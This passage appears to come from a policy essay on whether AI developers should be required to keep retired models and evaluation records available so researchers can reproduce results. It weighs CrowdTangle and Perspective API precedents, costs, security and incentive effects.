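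The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, so its data duty doesn't apply to a model that a company sells through an API. Even if a chatbot that searches the web counted as a search engine, the duty would concern data publicly visible on the service, and a retired model's weights were never public.

Replacing a model also differs in practice from closing a data tool. After CrowdTangle closed, the posts were still on Facebook, and Meta could provide them through another tool. When a developer replaces a model, researchers lose the thing they were studying, and the Codex papers showed that a newer model can't take its place, even if it suits a business.

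A replacement duty could still apply to how people access a model. A developer that closed its public service could offer the same snapshot on request, much as Meta moved researchers from CrowdTangle to another tool. The CrowdTangle case suggests that a law should name the snapshot and the settings researchers can control, allow anyone who could use the old service for research to apply for the new one, and require the substitute to be ready before the old service closes.

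The duty would fit some graders better than models. Jigsaw is closing Perspective API without supplying an equivalent, and a law could require a company in Jigsaw's position to publish the last version or hand it to someone who will run it. Perspective is a fairly small classifier with a narrow purpose, so publishing it would raise fewer concerns than publishing a leading language model. But Jigsaw offered the tool for free, and companies might stop releasing free research tools if they could never simply close them. A duty to give long notice and publish what they safely can would discourage them less.

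### The case for a narrow duty of research access

The EU code already provides for outsiders to test the most advanced models and sets reasonable terms for them. A narrow duty could extend those terms for a fixed period after a model is retired, perhaps two years. It would require only large developers to run the retired model on certain days for approved applicants.

A two-year period after a model's retirement would cover much of the biomedical research that Wolfrath and colleagues counted. In all but 256 of their 3,715 cases of early retirement, the paper appeared before the model was retired, so researchers would have at least two years from publication to apply to check the results.

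The cost seems manageable for large companies. Under the earlier assumptions for a trillion-weight model, serving it one day a week would cost about $180,000 a year, including a quarter of an engineer's time. New York counts a developer as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. A company that size could afford this for several models, though the cost would add up if it retired one every month or two, as Anthropic did in 2026. A law could reduce the burden by requiring only one snapshot of each major model and letting developers charge part of the cost to applicants who can pay.

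Security is a more serious objection, because a running model needs more protection than an encrypted copy on a disk. But researchers who use the model through an API never receive its weights, so giving them access is much less risky than publishing the weights. The risk also depends on the model. GPT-6 Astra could do real damage with its cyber filters switched off, so evaluators may have to use a model like that inside a secure facility or ask a body such as AISI to run the tests.

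A duty to keep earlier models available need not slow the withdrawal of an unsafe one. Signatories to the EU code commit to restricting or withdrawing a model whose risks are unacceptable, and the Commission can order urgent measures that keep a model off the market. Both should take priority over a duty to provide access. A developer could shut down the public service immediately, suspend research access while it investigated, and restore that access under tighter conditions if it was safe to do so.

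The indirect effects are harder to rule out. If the duty to provide access began at retirement, a developer might postpone retirement to avoid it, leaving an old model with known weaknesses open to everyone. If the duty applied only to models with published safety results, developers would have a reason to publish less. A law could avoid both problems by starting the access period at a model's release and covering every model for which the developer already has to publish a report. Developers would then have no extra obligation for a model that stayed on public sale for the whole period.

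It is also uncertain how many people would use the access. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many applications it has received for Claude Opus 3. Angermeir and colleagues found that missing code and data stopped far more reproductions than retired models did. A government could ask developers to report such figures before deciding how many models to cover.

Better test records are more urgent than access to old models, and much cheaper to provide. If a rule like New York's deleted clause also covered raw outputs, authorised reviewers could correct scoring mistakes without running the model. The rule would also make later access more useful, because researchers would know the original prompts and settings. The EU could add such a rule fairly easily, since its code already requires developers to describe their evaluations and keep the descriptions for ten years.
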